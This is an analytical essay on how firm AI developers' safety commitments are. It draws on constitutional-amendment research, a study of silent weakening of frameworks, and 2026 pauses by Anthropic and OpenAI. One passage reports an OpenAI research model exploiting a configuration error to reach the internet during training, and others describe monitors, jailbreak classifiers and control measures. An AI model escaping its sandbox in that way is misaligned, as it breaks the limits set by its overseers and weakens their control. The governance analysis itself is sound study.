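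A better minimum commitment would bar the developer from releasing a model, or using it widely inside the company, while outside reviewers find its safety argument inadequate. The developer and its reviewers could still revise every test, threshold and safeguard as they learned more. The commitment would also have to be hard to amend. If the board could remove it for $10 million, an honest release would still net $210 million and the developer would go ahead. In this example, the limit holds only if the cheapest way to escape it costs more than $220 million. One way to raise that cost would be to apply amendments only to models whose review has not yet begun.

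A developer might refuse the full commitment because reviewers can be wrong and because a developer that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. It could accept a waiting period instead. If the reviewers found the safety argument inadequate, the developer would publish their finding and wait 60 days before release. Suppose the wait costs $60 million. The developer would still gain $160 million from releasing the model, and it would keep to the waiting period as long as escaping it cost more than $60 million. The waiting period therefore needs much less rigidity than an outright limit.

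It also gives other people time to use what they learn from the procedure. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026 suggests that a government could act within 60 days if it learned of a danger before release.

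## Measuring how rigid a commitment is

A waiting period protects the public only if the developer can't easily delete it. Outsiders can judge how firm such a promise is by studying the procedure for changing it, or by counting how often the developer has changed its promises before. Political scientists disagree about whether a country's amendment procedure or its history of amendments better predicts whether it will amend its constitution.

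### Scoring the rules for amending constitutions

*Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (Lutz, 1994) scores how hard constitutions are to amend by adding up points for each step an amendment must pass. Lutz looked for patterns in every amendment to the constitutions of the 50 American states since 1776, then checked those patterns against 32 national constitutions. He found that constitutions with harder amendment procedures are amended less often.

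Pew Research Center's *Hardest and easiest national constitutions to amend* applies an existing scoring method to 106 democracies, with higher scores for constitutions that are harder to amend. Hungary, where a single chamber must approve an amendment by two-thirds, scores 0.80. Germany requires two-thirds in both chambers and scores 1.60. The United States requires the same from both chambers of Congress, plus approval by three-quarters of the states, and scores 5.10. The states' approval accounts for 3.50 of that, more than twice the 1.60 for Congress.

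Tom Ginsburg and James Melton challenged this approach in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014). They compared 790 past and present constitutions and found that none of the formal amendment rules had a statistically significant effect on how often countries amended their constitutions. A country's "amendment culture", its shared attitude to changing the constitution, predicted this better. They measured it by how often the country had amended its previous constitution. They also found that researchers' indices of amendment difficulty agreed poorly with one another.

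Tsebelis (2021) defends the older view in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*. He objects that the earlier amendment rate is a poor measure of culture and can hide the effect of the formal rules. Ginsburg and Melton also included dictatorships, whose rulers may ignore the constitution.

Tsebelis built his own index for 94 democracies by adding up the share of votes required from each elected body. In Greece, three-fifths of one parliament and half of the next must agree, so the score is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. A second chamber counts for less if its party make-up resembles the first's. The scores range from 0.5 to 1.51, with an average of 0.88.

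Tsebelis found that when rigidity is one standard deviation higher, amendments are a third of a standard deviation less frequent (a coefficient of −0.335, with *p* = 0.0003). If rigidity is the only predictor, it explains only about 11 per cent (0.335²) of the differences between countries. Tsebelis thinks a loose fit is natural, because rigid rules prevent amendments but flexible rules only allow them, so countries with flexible rules may amend their constitutions every year or hardly ever. The relationship was stronger for the amendments that experts on each country rated as important.

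Studies still disagree about whether rigid rules reduce amendments. *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates* lists six that found they do and four that found no effect. *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?* examined up to 128 constitutional episodes in 54 countries and found that individualistic countries amended more often, which supports the idea that culture matters. But Ginsburg and Melton's measure no longer predicted change reliably once the analysis included cultural traits such as individualism.

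AI developers fit Tsebelis's account of flexible rules, in which an easy procedure for changing rules allows frequent changes but doesn't guarantee them. OpenAI's chief executive can approve a change that would need the board's approval at Anthropic, yet by September 2026 OpenAI had revised its framework once and Anthropic had revised its policy eight times.

Flexibility may also help a constitution survive. Zachary Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found in 2009 that countries were generally less likely to replace a constitution that was easier to amend, although extreme flexibility made replacement more likely again. Tsebelis doubts that extreme flexibility has this effect, because the three researchers inferred flexibility partly from how often countries had amended their constitutions, and again included dictatorships. Of the constitutions in his data that have lasted more than a century, six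 are flexible and three are rigid. But he had no data on constitutions that had already failed, so he could not estimate how long either kind lasts.

### Tracing 710 commitments

In September 2026, Zhu carried out a similar study of safety frameworks, collecting every public version from twelve developers. Seven of the developers had published at least two versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced what happened to each of their 710 commitments. The study counts as a commitment any statement that binds the developer to a practice, whether the wording is "must" or only "may".

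Zhu classified each commitment by whether the developer had retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added it. A relocated commitment survives only in another document or in a list of non-binding recommendations. If a change strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another, Zhu counted the commitment as weakened.

Zhu called a change material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the duty is, what the developer discloses or what follows from a test result. Zhu then checked whether the developer reported each material change in its own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement.

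| Change | What the developer's account told readers | Zhu's code |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's measure for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" | Exactly that | Announced |
| Microsoft's reviews of its framework went from every six months to at least every twelve | That it was "adjusting the update cadence" | Partially announced |
| Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause became a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" | Nothing | Silent |

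Let *M* be the number of material changes in a revision, *P* the number that the developer partially announced and *S* the number it left silent. The silent revision rate has two versions:

strict rate = (*S* + *P*)/*M*, lenient rate = *S*/*M*.

A vague mention counts as disclosure in the lenient rate but not in the strict rate. Zhu could calculate both rates for eight of the twelve revisions, but not for the other four, because xAI made those and published no account of them.

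| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Words in the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 4,710 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 14,274 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 1,971 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 863 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 358 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 1,353 |
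| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 291 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 2,139 |

On the strict reading, the developers' accounts did not identify 252 of the 392 material changes, or 64 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 59 to 69). On the lenient reading, they did not identify 118, or 30 per cent (26 to 35).

Long accounts of revisions were not much better than short ones at identifying what had changed. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was 40 times as long as Google DeepMind's account of its version 3.1, but left a larger share of the changes unidentified. Developers that listed more separate items tended to leave fewer changes unidentified, although eight revisions are too few to establish this.

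### Which changes readers miss

Across the twelve revisions, developers weakened, removed or relocated 230 of the 306 existing commitments that they materially changed, or 75 per cent. That figure excludes the 173 commitments they added. Counting every addition as a strengthening lowers the share of changes that weakened the framework to 48 per cent, but it treats a new duty to publish a report as making up for a lost duty to pause. Neither percentage therefore measures how much protection the public gained or lost.

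Weakenings were also harder to spot. On the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings, and the share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent, so developers failed to mention the two kinds of change about equally often. But they were vaguer about weakenings, mentioning 37 per cent of them without saying clearly what had changed, compared with 22 per cent of strengthenings.

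Zhu doesn't conclude that developers meant to hide anything. The staff who write changelogs may be more eager to describe a new procedure they worked on than an old promise they dropped. Either way, someone who reads only the changelog will think the framework is stronger than it is.

The study has serious limits. It is a preprint by a single author, who wrote the coding rules, knew the hypothesis and settled the disputed cases. No other person coded the commitments independently. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and carried out the later checks. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the developers in the study.

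The lenient rate is especially uncertain. It fell from 53 to 30 per cent after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, they agreed closely with Zhu on what had happened to each one, but their agreement on whether the developer had announced the change was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The finding that most changes to existing commitments weakened them is therefore more reliable than the exact rates at which developers left changes unannounced.

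The rates also depend on how finely Zhu divided the text. Suppose a developer rewrites a section containing six commitments and announces only one of the changes. Five changes are silent if each commitment is counted separately, but none is if the whole section counts as one change. When Zhu grouped the changes by section, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent. No comparable figure exists for other regulated industries, so nobody knows whether AI developers are unusually bad at reporting their revisions.

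### A duty to list every change

Existing law mainly requires developers to explain a revision. Zhu proposes also requiring them to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

A marked-up copy of the text would satisfy the proposed duty, according to Zhu. Anthropic has published one for five of its eight revisions, but not for the two largest. A marked-up copy prevents a change from being completely hidden, but readers still have to work out which edits matter. Zhu divided the marked-up copy of version 3.1 into 15 blocks of edits. Six were purely editorial, and the other nine produced five material changes. Anthropic did not say in anything it published whether two of those five changes made the commitment stronger or weaker.

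Developers and readers may disagree about whether a change strengthens or weakens a commitment. Anthropic called the two main changes in version 3.1 clarifications, whereas Zhu classified four of the five material changes as weakenings. Under the proposed duty, Anthropic would have had to label each change, and critics could have disputed specific labels. The duty would make quiet amendments more embarrassing and therefore less attractive, though no harder to pass.

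The duty would also need to cover files that developers replace without a new version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, most of which only made corrections. In one, however, Meta narrowed its whole framework so that it no longer covered models that merely matched the most capable ones.

### Scores at one moment

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks on how fully they met 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8, and the median was 18. A developer that adopted the group's best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so unsolved technical problems are not the only reason for the low scores.

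The gap was widest for governance, where the median score was 20 per cent and the best available practices would score 75. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

These scores don't show whether a framework is improving. A developer with 34 per cent may have risen from 20 or fallen from 50. Stelling and colleagues noticed that some commitments had weakened, and wrote that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening without change logs. The scores also go out of date. Anthropic, for example, has replaced the text that earned 34 per cent.

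### A scorecard for Anthropic

A fuller assessment would separately measure how hard the commitments are to change on paper, how often the developer changes them, in which direction, and how strong the wording is. Anthropic is the easiest developer to assess because it has published the most versions. The table covers its first seven revisions, up to 26 May 2026. Zhu traced three of them, and the descriptions of the other four come from Anthropic's own notes.

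| Version | Days in force | What the next revision did |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 392 | Weakened, removed or relocated 47 commitments, strengthened 10 and added 22 |
| 2.0 | 167 | Added a weapons threshold and split the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.1 | 44 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the threats a security standard must withstand |
| 2.2 | 286 | Weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26 |
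| 3.0 | 37 | Weakened 4 commitments and added 1 |
| 3.1 | 27 | Gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust powers over outside review |
| 3.2 | 27 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

Tsebelis's method gives a rough score for how hard it is to formally change a commitment. The requirement that Anthropic's board approve a change adds 0.5 if the board decides by simple majority, and the board's duty to consult the Trust adds almost nothing. The total is about equal to the lowest score among the 94 democracies. If the Trust also had to approve changes, the score could rise as high as 1, but only if the trustees' views differed enough from the directors'. The comparison is loose because voters elect the bodies that Tsebelis counts, unlike Anthropic's board and the Trust.

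The best published figure for strength of wording comes from Stelling and colleagues, although their criteria also measure what a framework contains. Grading only the verbs would be misleading. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to pause, and its 2024 policy said that the company "will act promptly" to reduce the risk. Both are firm promises, but the second requires much less. Zhu rejected a measure based only on verb strength because it would have missed most of the material changes.

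| Measure | Anthropic's result |
|---|---|
| Formal difficulty | About 0.5, where the average democracy scores 0.88 |
| Revision frequency | Seven revisions in 980 days, or one every 140 days on average |
| Direction of change | Weakened, removed or relocated 107 of the 121 existing commitments it changed in the three revisions that Zhu traced |
| Strength of wording | 34 per cent, the highest of twelve developers, for a text it has since replaced |

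Combining these into a single grade would hide that Anthropic does well on wording compared with its rivals but badly on direction. A reader deciding whether to rely on one of its promises needs to know both.

The average of 140 days is misleading because revisions became more frequent. The first four versions lasted 222 days on average, and the next three averaged 30. A prediction made on 26 May from the overall average would have put the next revision in mid-October. One based on the median, 44 days, would have put it on 9 July, a day after Anthropic issued version 3.4. A single accurate prediction is weak evidence, but it fits Ginsburg and Melton's view that habit is a useful guide.

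### Why frequency cannot separate learning from weakening

Counting revisions gives a small correction the same weight as a complete rewrite. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy (April 2026) left 56 of the previous 60 commitments materially unchanged. Version 2.0 (October 2024) left only 16 of 73 unchanged, and version 3.0 (February 2026) only 9 of 69. In constitutional terms, version 3.1 was an amendment, while the other two were replacements.

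A developer can also revise its framework rarely and still weaken it a great deal. OpenAI kept its first framework for 16 months, then weakened, removed or relocated 30 of the 32 existing commitments it changed. Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 seven months after version 3.0 and weakened 6 of the 16 existing commitments it changed. Treating frequent revision as a sign of weak commitment would therefore rank these two revisions in the wrong order.

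A developer that is learning quickly should also revise its framework often. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 89 days, it grows about threefold in 140 days and 21-fold in the 392 days that the first version of Anthropic's framework lasted. A framework might stay the same for that long only because nobody had checked it.

The direction of a developer's revisions helps show whether it is learning or giving in to commercial pressure, but doesn't settle the question. Suppose half the revisions by a developer that is only learning mostly weaken its commitments, compared with nine in ten by a developer giving in to pressure. Each such revision then multiplies the odds of pressure by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and three multiply them by about 5.8. Anthropic's 107 weakenings came from only three decisions, so treating them as 107 separate pieces of evidence would wrongly make the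 case for pressure look overwhelming.

The result also depends on how often honest learning would loosen a framework. If developers wrote their first frameworks too strictly, out of caution or ignorance, then learning would mostly loosen them. If it did so eight times in ten, three weakening revisions would multiply the odds of pressure by only 1.4, which is hardly any evidence. People who think the early commitments were about right will see the same revisions as much stronger evidence of pressure than people who think they were too strict.

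Comparing each revision with what the developer had just learned would provide better evidence. A developer that is learning should tighten its commitments when tests show that models are more dangerous than it expected, and loosen them when a safeguard proves unnecessary. If a developer loosens its commitments after both kinds of news, learning probably doesn't explain the revisions.

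## How developers' commitments fared when evidence arrived, 2023 to 2026

When a developer changes a safety commitment, outsiders have to compare the change with the news that came before it to tell whether the developer is learning or giving in to pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI have left enough of a record to try this. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its best-known promise, which was to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Over the following summer and autumn, both companies slowed down, mostly in ways their safety frameworks don't seem to have required.

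### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. According to Williams and Freund, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place before its models reached that level. Anthropic defined the second and third levels in detail. It deliberately left later levels largely blank because it was hard to say what models several generations away would need, so its commitment to pause extended to safeguards it hadn't yet described.

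Anthropic hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act too. By the time the hardest levels applied, it expected governments to help with safeguards that no single developer could build. But the duty to pause was Anthropic's own, and many readers overlooked the escape clause about rivals.

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite at Anthropic, accepts that people could easily get this impression and that the company was responsible for it.

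Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company kept its existing protections against helping people make chemical or biological weapons. For models that could automate AI research, it promised only to pursue the goals in its safety roadmap. Protecting model weights from theft by foreign states became a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic also promised to try to match any rival's safeguard if it had strong evidence that the safeguard was more effective and could match it at a similar cost.

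Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy started with strict safeguards for future models and allowed the company to lower them if rivals did less, while the new policy starts with weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals do more or if Anthropic has a clear lead. Rivals keep much of what they do private. When Anthropic can't find out what they are doing, the strict safeguards would have stayed in place under the old policy, but the weaker ones stay in place under the new one.

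The rewrite changed only the company's future obligations to the public and didn't lower any safeguard already in use, so the public can't yet measure any loss of protection.

### What the old policy did inside Anthropic

Karnofsky thinks the old policy did some good. His best example is resistance to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. To comply with the third safety level, Anthropic had to make its models hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers built classifiers to do this, largely because of pressure from the policy.

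Building the classifiers was only part of the job. Engineers had to fit them into the systems that serve customers and keep those systems fast and cheap. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, decided who could have an exemption, and made sure partner companies ran the same checks. Many of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky believes that without a publicly declared goal, only some teams would have done their part, and the models would have stayed easy to trick.

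This is evidence for having commitments, but not for making them rigid, because Anthropic's board could have removed the requirement at any time and the staff still did the work. Karnofsky thinks the goal had this effect because it was public, difficult but possible, and backed by the company's leaders, though he isn't sure it deserved all the effort it received. Some other developers also built classifiers against biological weapons, so Anthropic might have done so without the policy, though perhaps later or less thoroughly.

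The policy's effect on security was more mixed. Staff disagreed about what the third level required. Some thought that even a skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal a model's weights, a standard Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others assumed a lower standard, which he thinks the company would probably have met without some of the measures it took. Because weights are very large files, the company put much of its effort into limiting how fast data could leave its network. Karnofsky considers that a reasonable bet but worries that it drew attention from many small, dull fixes that would have protected against more kinds of attack.

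Mathur reports that by November 2026 Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That fits Karnofsky's worry but doesn't confirm it, because AI tools had become much better at finding flaws, and Amodei says the number is typical of the industry.

Clearer wording would have prevented the disagreement over insiders. Anthropic narrowed the standard in May 2025, the month it first applied these safeguards, by excluding more kinds of insider. This clarified the standard by making it easier to meet. The choice between network limits and ordinary repairs is a better argument for flexibility, because nobody could have known in 2023 which would matter more.

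### Safeguards that nobody could build in time

Karnofsky's main objection concerns the higher levels. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the next thresholds within two years, and most people took the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once they did. He thought Anthropic could build such protection that quickly only by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the strictest of RAND's security standards was "currently not possible".

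Staff preparing for those levels could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon. Karnofsky says neither option created the urgency that the jailbreak goal did. He concludes that a commitment motivates people best when its target is ambitious but achievable.

But the old policy prescribed a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Karnofsky argues that keeping this promise would have been a mistake while rivals carried on, not that Anthropic would have been unable to keep it. He also says that he never considered a solo pause a core aim of such policies, and that by 2026 the poor prospects for regulation had been known for some time.

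The case for flexibility depends on developers learning things they couldn't have known when they made the promise. Anthropic did learn that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it learned how much work the third level took. But if pausing alone was a bad idea from the start, Anthropic needed better judgement in 2023 more than it needed an easy way to amend its policy in 2026.

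Karnofsky also says he felt enormous pressure not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions. Dropping the pledge removes that pressure, but letting outsiders judge whether a model has crossed the threshold would also reduce it while keeping the pledge. His experience therefore supports using an outside judge at least as strongly as it supports weakening the pledge.

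### If rivals carry on

Anthropic's argument about rivals depends on how they would respond to a pause. Suppose, with invented figures, that the expected harm from AI is 50 if Anthropic keeps going, 80 if it pauses and a less careful rival takes the lead, and 10 if its pause persuades the others to stop as well. If *p* is the chance that they stop, Anthropic should pause when

10*p* + 80(1 − *p*) < 50,

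that is, when *p* is above three-sevenths, or about 43 per cent.

Karnofsky clearly thinks *p* was far lower in early 2026. He expected some companies close behind the leaders to treat a pause as an opportunity, and thought Anthropic would look deluded if it raised an alarm without convincing evidence. Williams and Freund are more hopeful. They think a pause would have credibly signaled danger and could have encouraged others to act, although they doubt Anthropic would ever have paused.

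A promise to pause only when *p* is high would be hard to write, because nobody can measure *p*. Karnofsky also rejects promises that depend on what rivals do, since Anthropic often can't see their safeguards or unreleased models. A law that stopped every developer would raise *p* to 1. His argument therefore supports outside enforcement more than leaving each company free to decide.

Several critics object that Anthropic treated the political climate as something it couldn't influence. They argue that its leaders might have made a coordinated pause more likely by saying plainly that they wanted one. Williams and Freund argue that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

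The company's public position changed less than seven months after the rewrite, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He said that investment in preventing harm was no longer enough on its own. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer. A developer that had based a long-lasting commitment on political conditions in February would have had to reconsider it by September.

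### Whether people relied on the promise

Some critics say that people chose careers partly because of the pause pledge, and that Anthropic broke a meaningful promise to them. If so, the pledge changed how other people behaved beforehand, as Kydland and Prescott thought a commitment could. It would also mean that some of the harm from changing the pledge fell on people who had no say in the decision.

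Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what, or of who made important plans because of those promises. Habryka's conversations are one such account of what employees said, but they don't show how many people acted on it. Nobody has surveyed the engineers who joined Anthropic or the officials who might have regulated it sooner. How much people relied on the pledge is therefore unknown, and so is much of the harm done by dropping it.

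Habryka also argues that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. He thinks Anthropic should have described the policy as its current plans. That wording would have been better, but it would have earned the company less trust than the stronger language did. If Habryka is right, thezvi's complaint that the new policy rests on trust applies to the old one too.

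Karnofsky disputes that the company could revise the policy at will. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, and it took a year of hard work. Amendments required only the board's approval, but in practice the policy was much harder to change than that suggests. He says the delay did harm because the old requirements were distorting safety work every day.

However, the difficulty was almost entirely internal. Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day it took effect, so people who had relied on the old promise had no formal chance to object. The demanding procedure delayed the company but gave outsiders little of the protection it could have given. A month's public notice would have added little time to a year's work.

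Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the pledge and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have encouraged it to claim that it was adding little risk. Or it could drop the pledge openly and explain why. They prefer the third because they think it is better to be honest about a promise than to leave one in place that the company won't follow.

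That comparison is persuasive if Anthropic is the only party that can act, but it omits the option of a pledge with an outside judge, which would have made the escape clause harder to abuse. Williams and Freund also worry that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more about their risks. Anthropic credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones, so it has little reason to assume that rivals will ignore the rewrite.

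### When OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI's framework required it to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused the work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown.

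OpenAI acted before the commitment's wording required it to, when it only suspected that Astra had reached the threshold. But it stopped less work than the wording suggested. Work that met the new requirements continued, although a significant number of tasks were still on hold on 18 August. The commitment made OpenAI act, but the company decided how much to stop. The framework set no minimum for the safeguards that would end a halt, so OpenAI could satisfy the commitment by writing a standard and meeting it.

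Less than four weeks after its first announcement, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, which is some evidence against the fear that developers won't admit crossing a threshold. OpenAI could keep developing the model under stricter security. Anthropic, too, applied its third level of safeguards in 2025 when it couldn't rule out the danger, and it considered the burden reasonable. But Anthropic rewrote the requirements that might have led to a years-long pause, and it did so before declaring that any model had triggered them. Three cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they fit Karnofsky's view that developers apply a threshold more readily when they can bear the consequences.

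OpenAI's other steps had less support from a written commitment. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it stopped running its most capable models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. OpenAI gave the incident and the need for better monitoring and security as its reasons, and cited no clause that required the two-week pause.

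On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. IT Home's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese press report, says OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company needed more time to meet "our safety standards", but does not identify a particular clause.

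The last case is the hardest to classify. The framework barred OpenAI from releasing a model with High or Critical abilities until it had sufficiently minimised the risks, so a written commitment may have required the decision. But OpenAI had also introduced new requirements since July, including structured safety arguments and stronger evidence that models behave as intended, and may have been applying those instead.

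### Anthropic's six weeks

Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks. He wanted time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment.

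The company moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects, after moving dozens earlier. Mathur reports that Amodei called the delay substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Smaller research projects continued. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic will postpone the start again if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

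Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained leading model for research on making future models more capable. Staff may use the model for safety and security research during that time. The wait gives people time to study the new model before it helps build the next one.

None of the reported reasons for the delay is a requirement in Anthropic's policy, and the company had removed its pledge to pause in February. In April it had confirmed in the policy that it could be more careful than the policy required, and it used that freedom here. Anthropic therefore chose to take the kind of step that the old pledge was supposed to guarantee, though the delay was much shorter than the pause Karnofsky had feared.

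Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that outsiders never saw the original November date or any proof that the work had stopped. Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. The post adds that the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing prospectus, filed on 26 October. The post argues that some delay occurred, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

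That is a narrow form of outside enforcement. Anthropic can face penalties under securities law for misdescribing a delay to investors, but the law can't make it wait until its safeguards are good enough. METR's evaluators, who have had access similar to an employee's since October, might be able to check more.

The table sets out what seems to have produced each step.

| Step in 2026 | Written requirement | What produced the step |
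|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows work on Astra, August | Halt development at the Critical level until safeguards are specified | The framework, with OpenAI choosing the details |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks, summer | None cited | Discretion after an incident |
| OpenAI stops training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, September | None known | Discretion after an incident |
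| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, autumn | Minimise severe risks before release, if the model has High or Critical abilities | Unclear |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining, November | None known | Discretion without an incident |

The frameworks may still have influenced the discretionary steps. OpenAI had both staff to test for dangerous cyber abilities and a vocabulary for reporting the results, partly because its framework required them. A company without a framework might not have noticed as early that it had a reason to slow down.

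### A rewrite that lagged behind practice

OpenAI said in August that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. Journalists described this as a rewrite (e.g. Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). At the end of September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any large reinforcement learning run, but its own framework still didn't require this.

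The new framework doesn't seem to have appeared by early December, more than 15 weeks after the announcement. OpenAI did revise its Model Spec in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, but that is a separate document describing how its models should behave. In November the company rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical under its safety framework, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, so the existing scale was still in use.

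Meanwhile OpenAI had adopted strict new practices outside the framework. If its monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By November the company also had a system that could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and it believed that the responsible way to train its most capable models was without live internet access.

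These practices may protect the public better than the April 2025 text. They also seem easier to abandon, because OpenAI described them in posts on its website and wouldn't have to amend its framework to drop them. The company could reasonably wait to learn which practices worked before formally committing to them. But METR found that the length of tasks models can handle doubles in 89 days. Anthropic took a year to replace its policy, and OpenAI has already taken longer than 89 days. Developers that wait for a complete rewrite may always be writing commitments for models they have already replaced. OpenAI could instead have added a term on internal testing in August and revised the rest later.

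A company can also narrow a promise made outside its framework when carrying it out. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's offer to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

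thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but judges that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI linked the programme to a different promise, the voluntary accord it signed at the White House, and didn't mention the earlier one. It was also only a first phase, so the company may still do what Altman promised.

### How much these cases can prove

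Within one year, developers both loosened and tightened their safety policies or practices, and Anthropic did both. It gave up a pledge that it had not yet had to act on, and later delayed a model without being required to. OpenAI tightened its practices before its written commitments. Someone who looked at only half of this record could conclude either that developers can't be trusted or that they don't need binding commitments.

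The circumstances also differed too much for a fair comparison. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it wasn't responding to a public disaster. OpenAI's summer pauses followed an attack on another company, with journalists and politicians watching. If a careful developer would pause after such an attack 95 per cent of the time, and one that cared only about its reputation 80 per cent of the time, then a pause multiplies the odds that the developer is careful by only about 1.2.

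A delay without an incident is stronger evidence that a developer is careful. If a careful developer would announce such a delay 30 per cent of the time and a less careful one 10 per cent, the announcement triples the odds that the developer is careful. But Anthropic's shares had been trading for only 11 days when Amodei published his essay, and a newly listed company may have extra reason to look responsible. If that raised the 10 per cent to 20, the announcement would increase the odds by only half. These percentages are invented, and people who start with different views of the companies could choose others.

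OpenAI drew a lesson from its September pause similar to Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be cautious without losing ground. The concern about rivals is more credible because both companies raised it, Anthropic when it loosened its written commitments and OpenAI after it became more cautious in practice. But both would also benefit if their competitors had to slow down.

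Nobody can observe what a more rigid pause pledge would have done. If Anthropic's trustees had been able to veto version 3.0, the company might have paused when its models became more capable, and other developers might have paused too or overtaken it. Anthropic might also have used its escape clause, or judged every model to be just below the threshold. In that last case, the pledge would have looked unbroken, and outsiders would have seen less reason to worry than they do now.
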